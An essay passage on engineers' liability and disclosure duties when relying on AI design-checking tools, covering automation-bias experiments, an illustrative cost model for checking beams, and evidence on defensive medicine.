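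Naser proposes that information is material if it could reasonably change an owner's or authority's decision. By that test, an engineer should disclose that the only check on a beam came from a tool whose vendor had excluded the task from its declared scope. This goes further than the position of NSPE's ethics board, which sees no general duty to disclose AI use, but it is consistent with the judge's reasoning about the warrant in Osorio's case.

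In the third pair, sensors monitor the columns of an office building and produce a daily risk score. Staff originally had to consult the engineer if the score passed 0.65 during a special event, such as the installation of heavy equipment. After false alarms from moving furniture, both engineers raise the threshold to 0.70. The first engineer revises the written procedure and keeps the rule about special events, but the second sends an email that omits it. When a conference brings in heavy displays and the score reaches 0.68, staff in the first building call the engineer, while staff in the second do nothing.

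An informal email could drop an out-of-scope declaration in the same way, whereas a controlled procedure would preserve it and record who changed it.

### Whether liability makes people check

In theory, liability should encourage checking, but it may have less effect on the engineer than on the vendor. Suppose one verdict in 1,000 hides a dangerous error, and one in 100 of those errors leads to a €1 million claim. The expected cost is €10 per beam. If a 20-minute check costs €30, an engineer thinking only about money would skip it, especially if an insurer would pay the claim.

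A vendor whose assistant assesses 100,000 such beams faces the same risk on a larger scale. If the vendor were liable for every claim, its expected cost would be €1 million. A €200,000 design change that prevented half of the errors would cut that cost by €500,000. Although the numbers are invented, this is a good argument for making the vendor pay at least part of the damages. If one verdict in 100 were dangerously wrong, the expected cost would be €100 per beam, and the engineer's check would also be worthwhile.

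Experiments on accountability have produced mixed results. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), which Laux and Ruschemeier cite, found that participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than others. An earlier simulator study of professional pilots (Mosier and colleagues, 1998) found no significant effect from making them accountable, but pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

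The pilots are the closer match for licensed engineers because both groups already have professional duties. However, the pilots' sense of responsibility was only correlated with extra checking and may not have caused it. Neither experiment exposed participants to the risk of a lawsuit.

In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied US military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue over negligent care. They found suggestive evidence that this immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. Doctors therefore seem to do more when patients can sue them, without making patients measurably safer. Engineers worried about lawsuits could likewise add pages to a calculation file without checking whether the beam can buckle.
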